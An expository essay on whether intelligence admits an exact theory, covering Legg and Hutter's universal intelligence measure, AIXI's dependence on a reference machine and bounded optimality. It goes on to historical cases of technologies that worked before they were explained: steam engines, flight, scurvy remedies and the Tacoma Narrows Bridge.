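Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. An environment, μ, is any task that a computer could simulate, including tasks that involve chance. After each action it returns an observation and a reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. Σ means adding up the results for every such environment, of which there are infinitely many.

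The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so Legg and Hutter have to fix one, which they call the reference machine.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments can't count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the formula 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, followed by 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing.

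Suppose the equation covers only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, giving them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. The one with the longest description is chess. A perfect chess program that can do nothing else scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that expects rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 in the two simpler environments and none at chess scores about 0.09, about ninety times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program.

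Agents that plan ahead also score higher on the measure. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it can slide down on the next turn for a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb, so it scores lower than one that looks two steps ahead.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the equation. The equation also may not capture what people want from an intelligent system, since people seldom care about performance in all computable environments, most of which look nothing like the Earth. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

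### The perfect agent and its reference machine

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score, and the measure is derived from it. At each step AIXI considers every program that could be generating its experiences. It discards those that conflict with what has happened so far and gives the shorter remaining programs more weight. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though he adds that it is more a definition than an algorithm.

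Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an exact value of Υ. To know K(μ), one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all in advance, so one cannot always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. One can keep improving an approximation of K(μ) without learning how close it is. Even if every value of K were known, calculating future rewards would take far too much computation.

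Legg and Hutter reply that a good definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, which nobody can fully check. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This is a fair defence, but a definition that isn't a practical test can't do for intelligence what Carnot did for engines. An engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures and compare a real engine with it, but nobody can say how far a real program falls short of AIXI.

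A worse problem concerns the choice of reference machine. The choice hardly seems to matter for Kolmogorov complexity, because a translation program lets one universal computer run anything written for another, so changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that the choice has little effect on prediction for the same reason. A program that predicts a sequence by favouring short explanations makes only a limited number of mistakes, and a different machine changes that limit by a constant.

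Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then describe an environment that seems ordinary while the agent keeps to the rule, but never gives another reward once the agent breaks it, an outcome they call hell. They pick a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI begins with a strong belief in it. Experience can't correct this belief while the agent keeps to the rule, because the environment produces the same observations as the ordinary ones, and the agent can only test the belief by risking hell.

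A number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of this bias. AIXI assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to the threat and ε/(1 + ε) to there being no threat. If ε is 0.1, these are about 0.91 and 0.09. Rewards here are scaled so that perfect success is worth 1, so breaking the rule has an expected value of at most 0.09. Obeying is better as long as the expected reward for following the rule is above 0.1. If the rule were to do nothing, this AIXI would keep doing nothing even for a reward only slightly above 0.1.

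The machine that causes this is not very different from a normal one, in one direction at least. With ε at 0.1, it can run any program written for the normal machine using at most four extra bits. Such a bias would barely affect a predictor, because it sees the next item in the sequence whatever it guessed and can learn from its mistakes, but an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes.

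The result undermines the measure of intelligence as well as the agent, because how agents rank depends on which reference machine the measure uses. An AIXI with a bad reference machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses a normal one, a result Leike and Hutter present under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid". If the machine used in the measure is chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

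Defenders can say that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard one still leaves someone to choose the standard. Hutter invented AIXI, yet he and Leike conclude that it is a "relative theory".

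They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI doesn't try enough actions to overcome its initial beliefs. A modified agent that explores more does eventually learn to act well in a certain average sense, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may enter traps it can't leave.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth. That knowledge would be a handicap in many other computable worlds. Rodney Brooks made a similar point against Sutton, noting how much useful knowledge designers put into successful AI systems.

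### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed a different kind of ideal two decades earlier, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They complained that AI's theoretical ideal was an agent that always takes the best action, which no real computer can do because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Engineers had no theory that allowed for this, so they fell back on trial and error.

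Russell and Subramanian compare programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the same environments. It runs the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected score. Such a program must exist because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of programs. For 8 megabytes, that number is 2 raised to a power of about 67 million. At least one of those programs would get the best results in tournament chess, even if nobody ever finds out which.

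They give a small case that one can solve by hand. An agent has three rules for making a decision. Rule A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds for an answer worth 0.7. A deadline will arrive at some moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has. Rule C gives the best answers, but it finishes in time in only 3 cases out of 10, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rule B finishes in time in half of the cases and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Doubling the speed of the computer halves all the times and changes the outcome:

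| Program | Expected value | Expected value on a computer twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rule B only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule C only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Rule A, then rule B | 0.25 | 0.375 |

No other sequence of the three rules beats 0.25 on the slow computer or 0.455 on the fast one. So on the slow computer, choosing the mediocre rule B is exactly right, not an approximation to something better. This gives rules of thumb a much more respectable place than AIXI does, since every practical method falls short of AIXI. It also explains why a good rule can stop being good when the hardware changes, which would puzzle anyone who looked only at the rule's record.

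The theory can also give useful guarantees when the designer doesn't know the deadline. The designer can build a program that runs a series of methods, giving each about twice as much time as the last. Russell and Subramanian show that on a computer four times as fast, this program does at least as well at every moment as the best program designed for the deadlines in question. They tested it on a simulated mail sorter, which must read each address before the next letter arrives, and the program sorted more letters more accurately across the whole range of arrival rates.

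Bounded optimality also depends on a reference machine, but this is not a problem because the machine is the actual computer the agent runs on. The environments are harder to specify, because someone has to supply their probabilities and the value of each result. Chapman's complaint that this is most of the work applies here too. Russell and Subramanian also acknowledged that they had dealt only with very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for more complicated ones. They expected the best designs to be rather arcane and thought that learning would play a large part in finding them. Bounded optimality clearly defines what engineers are looking for, but except in small cases it gives them little help in recognising it. Russell was still speaking about the idea as a foundation for AI in 2013, according to the *Programme* (2013) of the conference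 Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence.

### Momentum or fitness

By 2018 some people working on AI safety suspected that their disagreements about research came from a disagreement about the nature of intelligence. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records that Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" that September. He used it for the view that intelligence is like momentum in physics rather than fitness in biology. A ball's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever the ball is made of, but an animal's evolutionary fitness depends on its whole body and its environment. White fur helps a hare in snow and endangers it in a brown field, and no short formula predicts a hare's expected number of offspring from a description of the hare.

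Ngo thought people should start by doubting that intelligence has an exact theory, because it looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks, though he didn't claim to have proved that it is like fitness. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that physics isn't a simple theory of biology even though it covers every atom in an animal. In later discussion he argued more precisely that some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. One hare can be fitter than another, but there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal, and perfect rationality may be no more meaningful. Leike and Hutter's result gives him some support, since AIXI is what one gets by removing every limit on computing power, and they showed that its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice.

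Abram Demski, who worked on mathematical theories of agents, agreed that rationality is probably more like fitness, which surprised some readers, but he denied that this made a theory less worth having. Biologists can't calculate a hare's fitness from its anatomy, but they have built a great deal on the concept, including kin selection theory, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski thought that anyone who had noticed the similarities between living things should want to discover evolution, and that the same went for minds.

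The contrast between momentum and fitness is also less sharp than it looks, as others pointed out by mentioning the Price equation. In its simplest form, for offspring that resemble their parents exactly, this equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

change = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average number, and Cov(w, z) measures how far w and z vary together. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and leave three offspring each, while the other half are pale and leave one each. If dark counts as 1 and pale as 0, the covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the share of dark moths rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why dark moths leave three offspring, which someone has to find out by studying birds and tree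 bark.

Similarly, Legg and Hutter's equation states exactly how to combine an agent's results, but it gives no way to work out those results from a network's weights. A theory of intelligence could therefore be as exact as any in physics and still leave out most of what engineers want to know.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the argument should be about precision. People can build many layers of ideas on top of precise ones. A programmer adding two numbers needn't think about the chip's logic gates, because they behave almost exactly as theory predicts, and engineers have built search engines many layers above those gates. Imprecise theories support only things that they bear on directly. Knowing about evolution is enough to see that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, but nobody has built many layers of inventions on estimates of fitness. Shah expected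 theories of rationality to remain imprecise, and real AI systems to be at least two layers above them. According to the wiki page, Ngo doubts that an exact theory exists, whereas Shah mainly doubts that one would help make AI safe.

One participant objected that people have built companies on loose theories of management and governments on a loose theory of liberty. Shah counted these as one layer up. Another participant expected a theory of rationality under limited resources to be about as neat as electromagnetism, and admitted being troubled by AIXI's dependence on a programming language. A more modest hope was for something like complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are. It rarely supplies the best practical method, but it shows what kinds of method are worth looking for, as Chapman's proof about planning has already done.

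### Evidence that bears on the argument

The dispute is older than Ngo's name for it. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) tried to bring evidence to it in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, which asked how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles. At one extreme they put the view of John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins", a few other great physicists and a fraction of a Manhattan Project. At the other extreme is the view that the mind is like a Swiss army knife, a collection of specialized tools that evolution added one at a time.

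Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish the two views. If intelligence rests on simple principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same brain tissue. If it is a collection of special tricks, more tissue should be no more help than extra copies of the first half of a telephone directory are to someone who needs the second half. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve from simple nervous systems. On the other hand, people see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that the brain has specialised mechanisms for tasks our ancestors faced. Progress in AI had come from both general ideas and special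 tricks. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

They also set out what to expect under each answer. If intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people might understand it well enough to prove it safe. If not, progress should be gradual and the resulting systems should be black boxes. Deep learning has since shown features of both. One short update rule trains networks to translate, write software and solve research problems in mathematics, which seems to support the case for simple principles. But even the developers can't explain what the networks learn. Salamon and colleagues treated a simple method and a transparent result as going together, but a system can have the first without the second.

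In an abstract for a 1993 talk, Herbert Simon warned against expecting too much from mathematics in AI (Simon, 1993). He observed that a leading AI journal was publishing more theorems and fewer descriptions of working programs, and argued that most knowledge about machine intelligence had come from building programs and examining how they behaved. He thought the field resembled molecular biology or geophysics in having general statements about structure rather than anything like Newton's three laws of motion, and that too much formal work too early would stifle it. Pei Wang does want a single theory for people, animals and machines, but he agrees in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that it would be an empirical theory rather than a branch of mathematics, and he doesn't expect it to be perfect.

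Argument alone can still rule out some bad inferences, with results that no experiment will overturn. The maze shows that people needn't aim directly at a best answer just because one exists, and the planning proof shows that they can learn something useful from an ideal they can't reach. Leike and Hutter established that "the most intelligent possible agent" has no meaning until someone chooses a reference machine. Russell and Subramanian established that a rule of thumb can be the best possible program for a particular machine and task.

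But argument can't establish that human-like intelligence has a compact theory, because that depends partly on what the world is like. Salamon and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems. Across all possible sequences of noughts and ones, every rule for predicting the next digit is right exactly half the time, so a rule can do well only if the sequences it meets are special in some way. A general learner can therefore exist only if its tasks share regularities. The success of a single training method on language, images and mathematics is good evidence that they do, and people learned this by building neural networks.

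## Technologies that worked before they were explained

LeCun used historical examples to argue that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them. He wrote that attacking deep learning for its lack of theory is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. Watt greatly improved the steam engine in the 1760s, and Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits any such engine. Steam and flight fit LeCun's claim fairly well. The navy's cure for scurvy and a suspension bridge at Tacoma, Washington, are more awkward for him, because in both cases people did harm by changing something whose importance they didn't understand.

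### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, and reheating it used up much of the next charge of steam. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this in 1769, according to a note in the English version of Yamamoto's history of thermal science.

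Neither man had a theory of heat engines, because thermodynamics came later, but they did have some physics of air pressure. Experimenters in the seventeenth century had shown that the atmosphere presses on everything and can drive a piston into a vacuum.

More than fifty years after Watt's patent, Carnot complained in *Reflections on the motive power of heat* that the theory of steam engines was still "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". He wanted a complete theory, one that covered every case in advance, as mechanics already did for machines driven by animals or falling water. He wanted to know whether the work obtainable from heat had a limit, and whether some other substance would do better than steam.

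Carnot's argument needs only an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Running forwards, it takes heat from a hot body, such as a boiler, passes heat to a cold one, and does work. Running backwards, it uses the same amount of work to return the heat to the boiler. If somebody built an engine that got more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, put all the heat back in the boiler and still have work left over. The pair could then produce work forever without fuel. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine working between those temperatures can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, whatever substance it uses.

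Carnot based this on the common belief that heat is a fluid, caloric, which passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill. In fact an engine converts some of the heat into work. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument around 1850, and in its corrected form it gives a simple limit:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Th is the temperature of the boiler and Tc that of the condenser, both in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. For a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 313 K (40 °C), the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent, so even a perfect engine would waste 84 per cent of the heat. The high-pressure engines Carnot described had boilers at about 160 °C, which raises the limit to 28 per cent.

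Real engines did much worse. By Carnot's figures, the best ones, which drained mines in Cornwall, raised 195 tonnes of water by one metre for each kilogram of coal. In modern terms, they turned about 7 per cent of the coal's energy into work. An old engine at Chaillot, in Paris, raised 22 tonnes, which means it used less than 1 per cent of the energy.

Carnot estimated that a perfect engine using the full heat of a kilogram of burning coal would raise 3,920 tonnes of water one metre, twenty times as much as the Cornish engines did. This is impossible, because raising that much water takes about 38 million joules and a kilogram of his coal gives off only about 29 million. The caloric theory didn't require the work to come out of the heat, so it gave him no reason to suspect the estimate. With the same temperatures (he assumed 1,000 °C and 0 °C), the corrected formula gives about 2,350 tonnes.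 He had reached a correct principle from a false theory of heat, and the error affected only his numerical estimates.

Carnot could still use the principle to tell good ideas from bad ones. Inventors had built engines that ran on alcohol vapour, hoping to get more work from the same heat, and he could dismiss this advantage as imaginary. He could also explain why high-pressure engines were more economical. Burning coal offered a temperature drop of 1,000 degrees or more, but a typical good engine used only 120 degrees of it. High-pressure engines used more because their steam was hotter. He suggested burning fuel directly in the air that drives the piston, as car engines now do. He also considered using the hot exhaust of an air engine to heat a steam boiler, much as many gas-fired power stations do today.

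Few people noticed Carnot's book at the time, and engineers went on improving their engines without it. Not knowing the limit on efficiency mostly meant that they burned more coal than necessary, since a wasteful engine still pumps water. Boilers did burst and cause terrible accidents, as Carnot mentions, but preventing this took stronger boilers rather than a theory of efficiency.

### Wings and propellers

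Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, began with a formula that other people had already worked out:

lift = k × V² × S × C

V is the wind speed in miles per hour and S is the wing area in square feet. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. k is the Smeaton coefficient, which gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. Its accepted value was 0.005.

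According to NASA, the Wright brothers used these numbers to design their 1901 glider, which was meant to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of 5 degrees. In practice it could barely lift itself, and only at a much steeper angle. The brothers decided that a coefficient of about 0.0033 fitted their measurements better, and the modern value is 0.00326.

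This correction lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165. But according to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, the glider had produced only a third of the predicted lift, or about 83 pounds, so the error in the coefficient accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. Wilbur suspected Lilienthal's tables. The brothers attached a small curved surface and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel so that the wind on each pushed the wheel in opposite directions. They mounted the wheel on the front of a bicycle and rode it through calm air. Lilienthal's table predicted that the two would balance with the curved surface at 5 degrees, but they balanced at 18. In October 1901 Wilbur was certain that the table was badly wrong.

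He changed his mind within weeks. The brothers built a wind tunnel, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire, and by mid-December, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, they had found that the tables were mostly right. Lilienthal had measured one kind of wing, and the brothers had applied his numbers to wings of different proportions, for which they weren't valid. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they tried more than 200 wing shapes and studied 57 of them thoroughly.

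Designers had long kept using the wrong coefficient, which other people had derived from an eighteenth-century paper by the engineer John Smeaton. Samuel Langley and others had already measured lower values, as Wilbur Wright discovered when he looked them up. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission quotes a description of the old value as unquestioned for almost 150 years, which is therefore a little too strong.

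The Wrights flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky worked out how lift depends on the circulation of air around a wing between 1902 and 1906, but designers could not calculate the lift of a real wing, which has tips, until Ludwig Prandtl developed his theory towards the end of the First World War. So LeCun is right about the order of events, provided "theory" means something a designer can use. But the brothers had an equation that showed them which quantities to measure, so they were not working by blind trial and error, even though the numbers in the equation were inaccurate.

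They also realised that a propeller is a wing that travels in a circle, which *1903 Wright Propellers* counts among their most important conclusions. This idea was useful, but it didn't tell a designer which shape would suit a given aircraft. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes how he and Everett Lesley investigated this at Stanford University in 1917. They made 48 model propellers, spread fairly evenly over the range of possible designs. In each run they kept the wind nearly steady, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and varied the propeller's speed while measuring its pull and the effort needed to turn it.

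The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti wrote a case study of these tests in 1979. He called the method parameter variation. Engineers change one quantity at a time and record the performance, and designers can then use the results without knowing why performance varies as it does. Smeaton had worked this way too. According to *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, he varied the parameters of waterwheels and windmills to find the best design, test hypotheses and arrive at general maxims.

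Parameter variation still needs a little theory, because nobody flies with a three-foot model. Durand's report includes a discussion of the "law of similitude", which relates models to full-sized propellers. In its simplest form, two propellers of the same shape work equally efficiently if they have the same value of

V/(nD)

where V is the speed of flight, n the rate of rotation and D the diameter. A three-foot model turning 1,200 times a minute at 40 miles an hour therefore stands in for a nine-foot propeller turning 800 times a minute at 80. This follows from comparing units, with no account of how air flows round a blade, but it ignores the stickiness and compressibility of air. Durand and Lesley later checked it against propellers in flight, in a 1926 report that Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists.

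Even when a theory exists, engineers and scientists may want to know different things about it. From 1946 to 1948, Vincenti directed tests of wings at supersonic speeds. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, he contrasts such work, done to assess whether a theory is useful for design, with scientists' use of theory to understand the world.

### Scurvy

A glider with too little lift fails on the first windy day, but scurvy takes weeks or months to appear, so people could go on making the same mistake about it for decades. On one ship in Lord Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s, the disease killed at least 380 of the 510 men.

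In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on the naval ship *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them the same food and divided them into pairs. Each pair received a different treatment, which the U.S. Naval Institute lists as cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a paste of plant extracts, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The two men who ate the fruit recovered much faster than the rest.

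Ulrich Tröhler, a historian writing for the James Lind Library, calls this "controlled empiricism". Lind knew how to compare treatments fairly, but he had no theory to guide which ones he chose, and he gave no reason for choosing those six. His trial succeeded because one of them happened to contain vitamin C.

He also didn't know what he had to preserve. Fresh fruit goes bad at sea, so he recommended heating the juice for several hours until it thickened into a concentrate called "rob". Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and later observers found that rob did no good. Meanwhile David Macbride, who thought scurvy was a kind of putrefaction, was promoting an infusion of malt, which was cheap and easy to store. Captain Cook praised the malt and thought little of the rob. His crews did have very little scurvy, but Tröhler attributes this to his leadership and his supplies of fresh vegetables.

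Better counting ended the navy's confusion. During and after the American War of Independence, surgeons such as Gilbert Blane collected figures from whole fleets. In 1793, by one account, ships carrying lemon juice preserved with alcohol reached Madras after nineteen weeks at sea without any scurvy. The Admiralty approved a generous issue of lemon juice in 1795, forty-two years after Lind published his trial. In 1815 Blane reported that the main naval hospital had received only two cases of scurvy in four years. LeCun could cite lemon juice as a strong example of a remedy that worked without an explanation, since nobody identified vitamin C until 1928.

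In the 1860s the Admiralty switched from lemons to cheaper limes from a British plantation in the Caribbean. BBC's *James Lind* traces the choice to Lind's suggestion that the acid in lemons cured scurvy. Limes are acidic too, but they contain only about half as much vitamin C. Naval surgeons had long treated the two fruits as equivalent. In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, Gillespie had asked for the "juice of limes or lemons" in the 1780s, and thought that lime juice from a captured Dutch ship was nearly as good as fresh. Neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone in Lind's own trial, which was evidence against the acid explanation.

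For a while the change seemed to do no harm, probably because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors got fresh food before they ran short of the vitamin. Polar expeditions had no such protection, and when the *Alert* and the *Discovery* went to the Arctic in 1875, both crews suffered badly from scurvy although the men took lime juice every day. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* quotes a report from another polar voyage, on which lime juice seemed to help one patient but not a second. The report suggested that the second man had been worrying too much about his wife and children.

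By 1900 doctors had begun to doubt that citrus juice prevented scurvy, though it had nearly rid the navy of the disease. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical editorial, asked whether the daily dose was a mere fetish. It discussed a theory that scurvy was poisoning from tainted food. There was some evidence for this. Explorers and Arctic peoples who ate fresh meat stayed healthy without any juice. In an experiment, monkeys that ate meat from newly opened tins stayed well, but those that ate meat from tins left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the old meat plus an apple or a banana each day. They also fell ill, though less severely, which seemed to count against fruit. We now know that fresh meat contains some vitamin C, and that apples and bananas contain much less than lemons.

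The editorial avoided calling the question settled, but its readers could reasonably have concluded that citrus juice was useless. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* describes scurvy as a major worry in planning Robert Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901 to 1904, and some of his men still got it.

Measuring vitamin C would have prevented all this, but nobody knew it existed. The rule "give the men citrus juice" had an excellent record, but that record came from fresh or well-preserved lemons. People who thought the acid was the active ingredient had no reason to regard limes as a new and untested drug. A new trial of lime juice on sailors with scurvy could have exposed the mistake, even without a theory.

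### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

At Tacoma the trouble came from engineers who did have a theory. In a suspension bridge, cables hold up the deck, and a girder or truss along the deck keeps it from bending too much. Older calculations treated the girder as the main source of stiffness. Deflection theory, which Austrian engineers developed, also took account of how the tight cables resist being pulled out of shape. In its simplest form, the load needed to bend a length L of deck into a smooth curve is proportional to

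EI(π/L)⁴ + H(π/L)²

EI is the stiffness of the girder and H is the tension in the cables. If the span L doubles, the girder's term falls to a sixteenth but the cables' term falls only to a quarter. In a very long bridge the girder therefore adds little stiffness, so a deep one seems wasteful.

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had designed a conventional bridge with a truss 25 feet deep, estimated to cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer from New York, replaced the truss with a solid girder only 8 feet deep. His main span was 2,800 feet long, 72 times the width of the deck, making it more slender than any built before. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* reports that reviewers in 1938 cited deflection theory and saw no cause for concern. The state's own experts disagreed. The *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* from the state transport department (WSDOT) reports that they called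 the plan "fundamentally unsound" and blamed it on a desire to save money. The lowest construction bid was about $5.6 million, and the project went ahead.

Moisseiff included wind in his calculations, but according to the American Physical Society, he assumed it would push the deck only sideways. The deck was heaving up and down before the builders had finished it. On the morning of 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the wind reached 42 miles an hour. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* describes how the deck, which had been rising and falling 38 times a minute, suddenly began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. Within about an hour most of the main span had fallen into the water, but the people on the bridge had already crawled to safety.

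*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the official investigation, found that Moisseiff had designed the bridge well for all the steady forces that engineers usually considered. A steady sideways wind would not have destroyed the bridge, but motion, which his calculations left out, did. The investigators warned that a bridge stiff enough for steady loads may not be stiff enough for moving air.

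An older rule of thumb, to build suspension bridges heavy and stiff, would have prevented the disaster. Engineers adopted it after wind wrecked several light, flexible bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling followed it in the Brooklyn Bridge. The last major failure was in 1889, and by the 1930s, WSDOT says, leading designers believed that traffic and bad workmanship had caused the early collapses. Deflection theory then seemed to give them good reason to drop the extra stiffness, which they saw as a needless expense. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think a bridge built to it would still be standing.

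WSDOT mainly attributes the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to flutter, in which the twisting of the deck alters the air flow in a way that feeds more twisting. Physics teachers often explain it as resonance, in which regular gusts or swirls of air push a bridge in time with its natural rhythm. However, *Tacoma Bridge Failure* gives a frequency of about one swirl a second for that wind, which doesn't match the deck's one twist every five seconds. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, still found no agreement on why the motion changed so suddenly, and proposed a cause in the structure itself.

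Engineers built a safe replacement for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before they agreed on why the original had collapsed. In 1941 the investigators said that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable length, and that further research would make such bridges cheaper. A professor at the University of Washington tested models of the replacement in a wind tunnel, and it opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep. American bridges built with federal money now have to pass a wind-tunnel test at the design stage. Lacking a full theory was therefore less dangerous than cutting the safety margin as if engineers had one.

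The Quebec Bridge had collapsed in a similar way in 1907, killing 74 workers. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes a reporter who complained that the designers had applied the rules for ordinary steel columns to enormous ones that nobody had tested. In all these cases a good record encouraged people to do something that the record didn't cover. Othmar Ammann, one of the Tacoma investigators, thought some of this was unavoidable. He wrote that when a new structure is so large that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, engineers have to rely on judgment and accept that progress will involve occasional failures. Such failures are easier to accept when people can see a bridge deck heaving and get off than when there is no warning.

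### Which cases people remember

LeCun listed a few famous inventions that came before their theories, but he would need to count inventions to show that this "almost always" happens. People remember Newcomen and the Wrights because their machines worked, and mostly forget the workshops that had no theory and produced nothing.

Alchemy is the obvious omission. Its practitioners learned a good deal of practical chemistry, but no chemical process can turn lead into gold, because gold is an element. An alchemist could have cited his real laboratory successes to argue, much as LeCun does, that practice normally runs ahead of theory. His argument would have been just as good, even though he could never have made gold that way.

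Lind's scurvy trial is useful here because he reported his failures. He compared six treatments then in use, and only one, oranges and lemons, worked. The failures included seawater, which cost nothing and which the navy's administrators had favored. Six remedies for one disease are too few to show how often unexplained methods work in general, but a history of medicine that included only the successes would greatly overstate the rate.

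Whether a technology came before its theory also depends on which theory one picks. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun says, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves in the 1860s. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. Nuclear reactors came after the physics of the nucleus. Some partly wrong theories have also guided builders. Physics Today's *clippers yachts and the false promise of the wave line* describes a nineteenth-century theory that a ship with a hollow-curved bow would make no bow wave. Its inventor was right that making waves slows a ship, but wrong that a hull could be shaped to avoid making them.

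Optimists about theory face the same difficulty, because they chose their examples after the theories had arrived. Jamie Simon and colleagues also cite steam and flight, but as grounds for expecting a theory of deep learning to follow the practice and to explain more than the machines that prompted it. Thermodynamics did go far beyond engines, and aerodynamics helped explain how birds fly. But a craft that never got a theory, or got a useless one, wouldn't have been chosen as an example.

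A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The steam engine shows that a technology can be useful for a century without a theory of its limits, and the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows that more theory doesn't always make engineering safer. To find out how often simple rules do well, researchers have to choose the problems before they know the results and count failures as well as successes.

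## Experiments comparing simple decision rules with full statistical models

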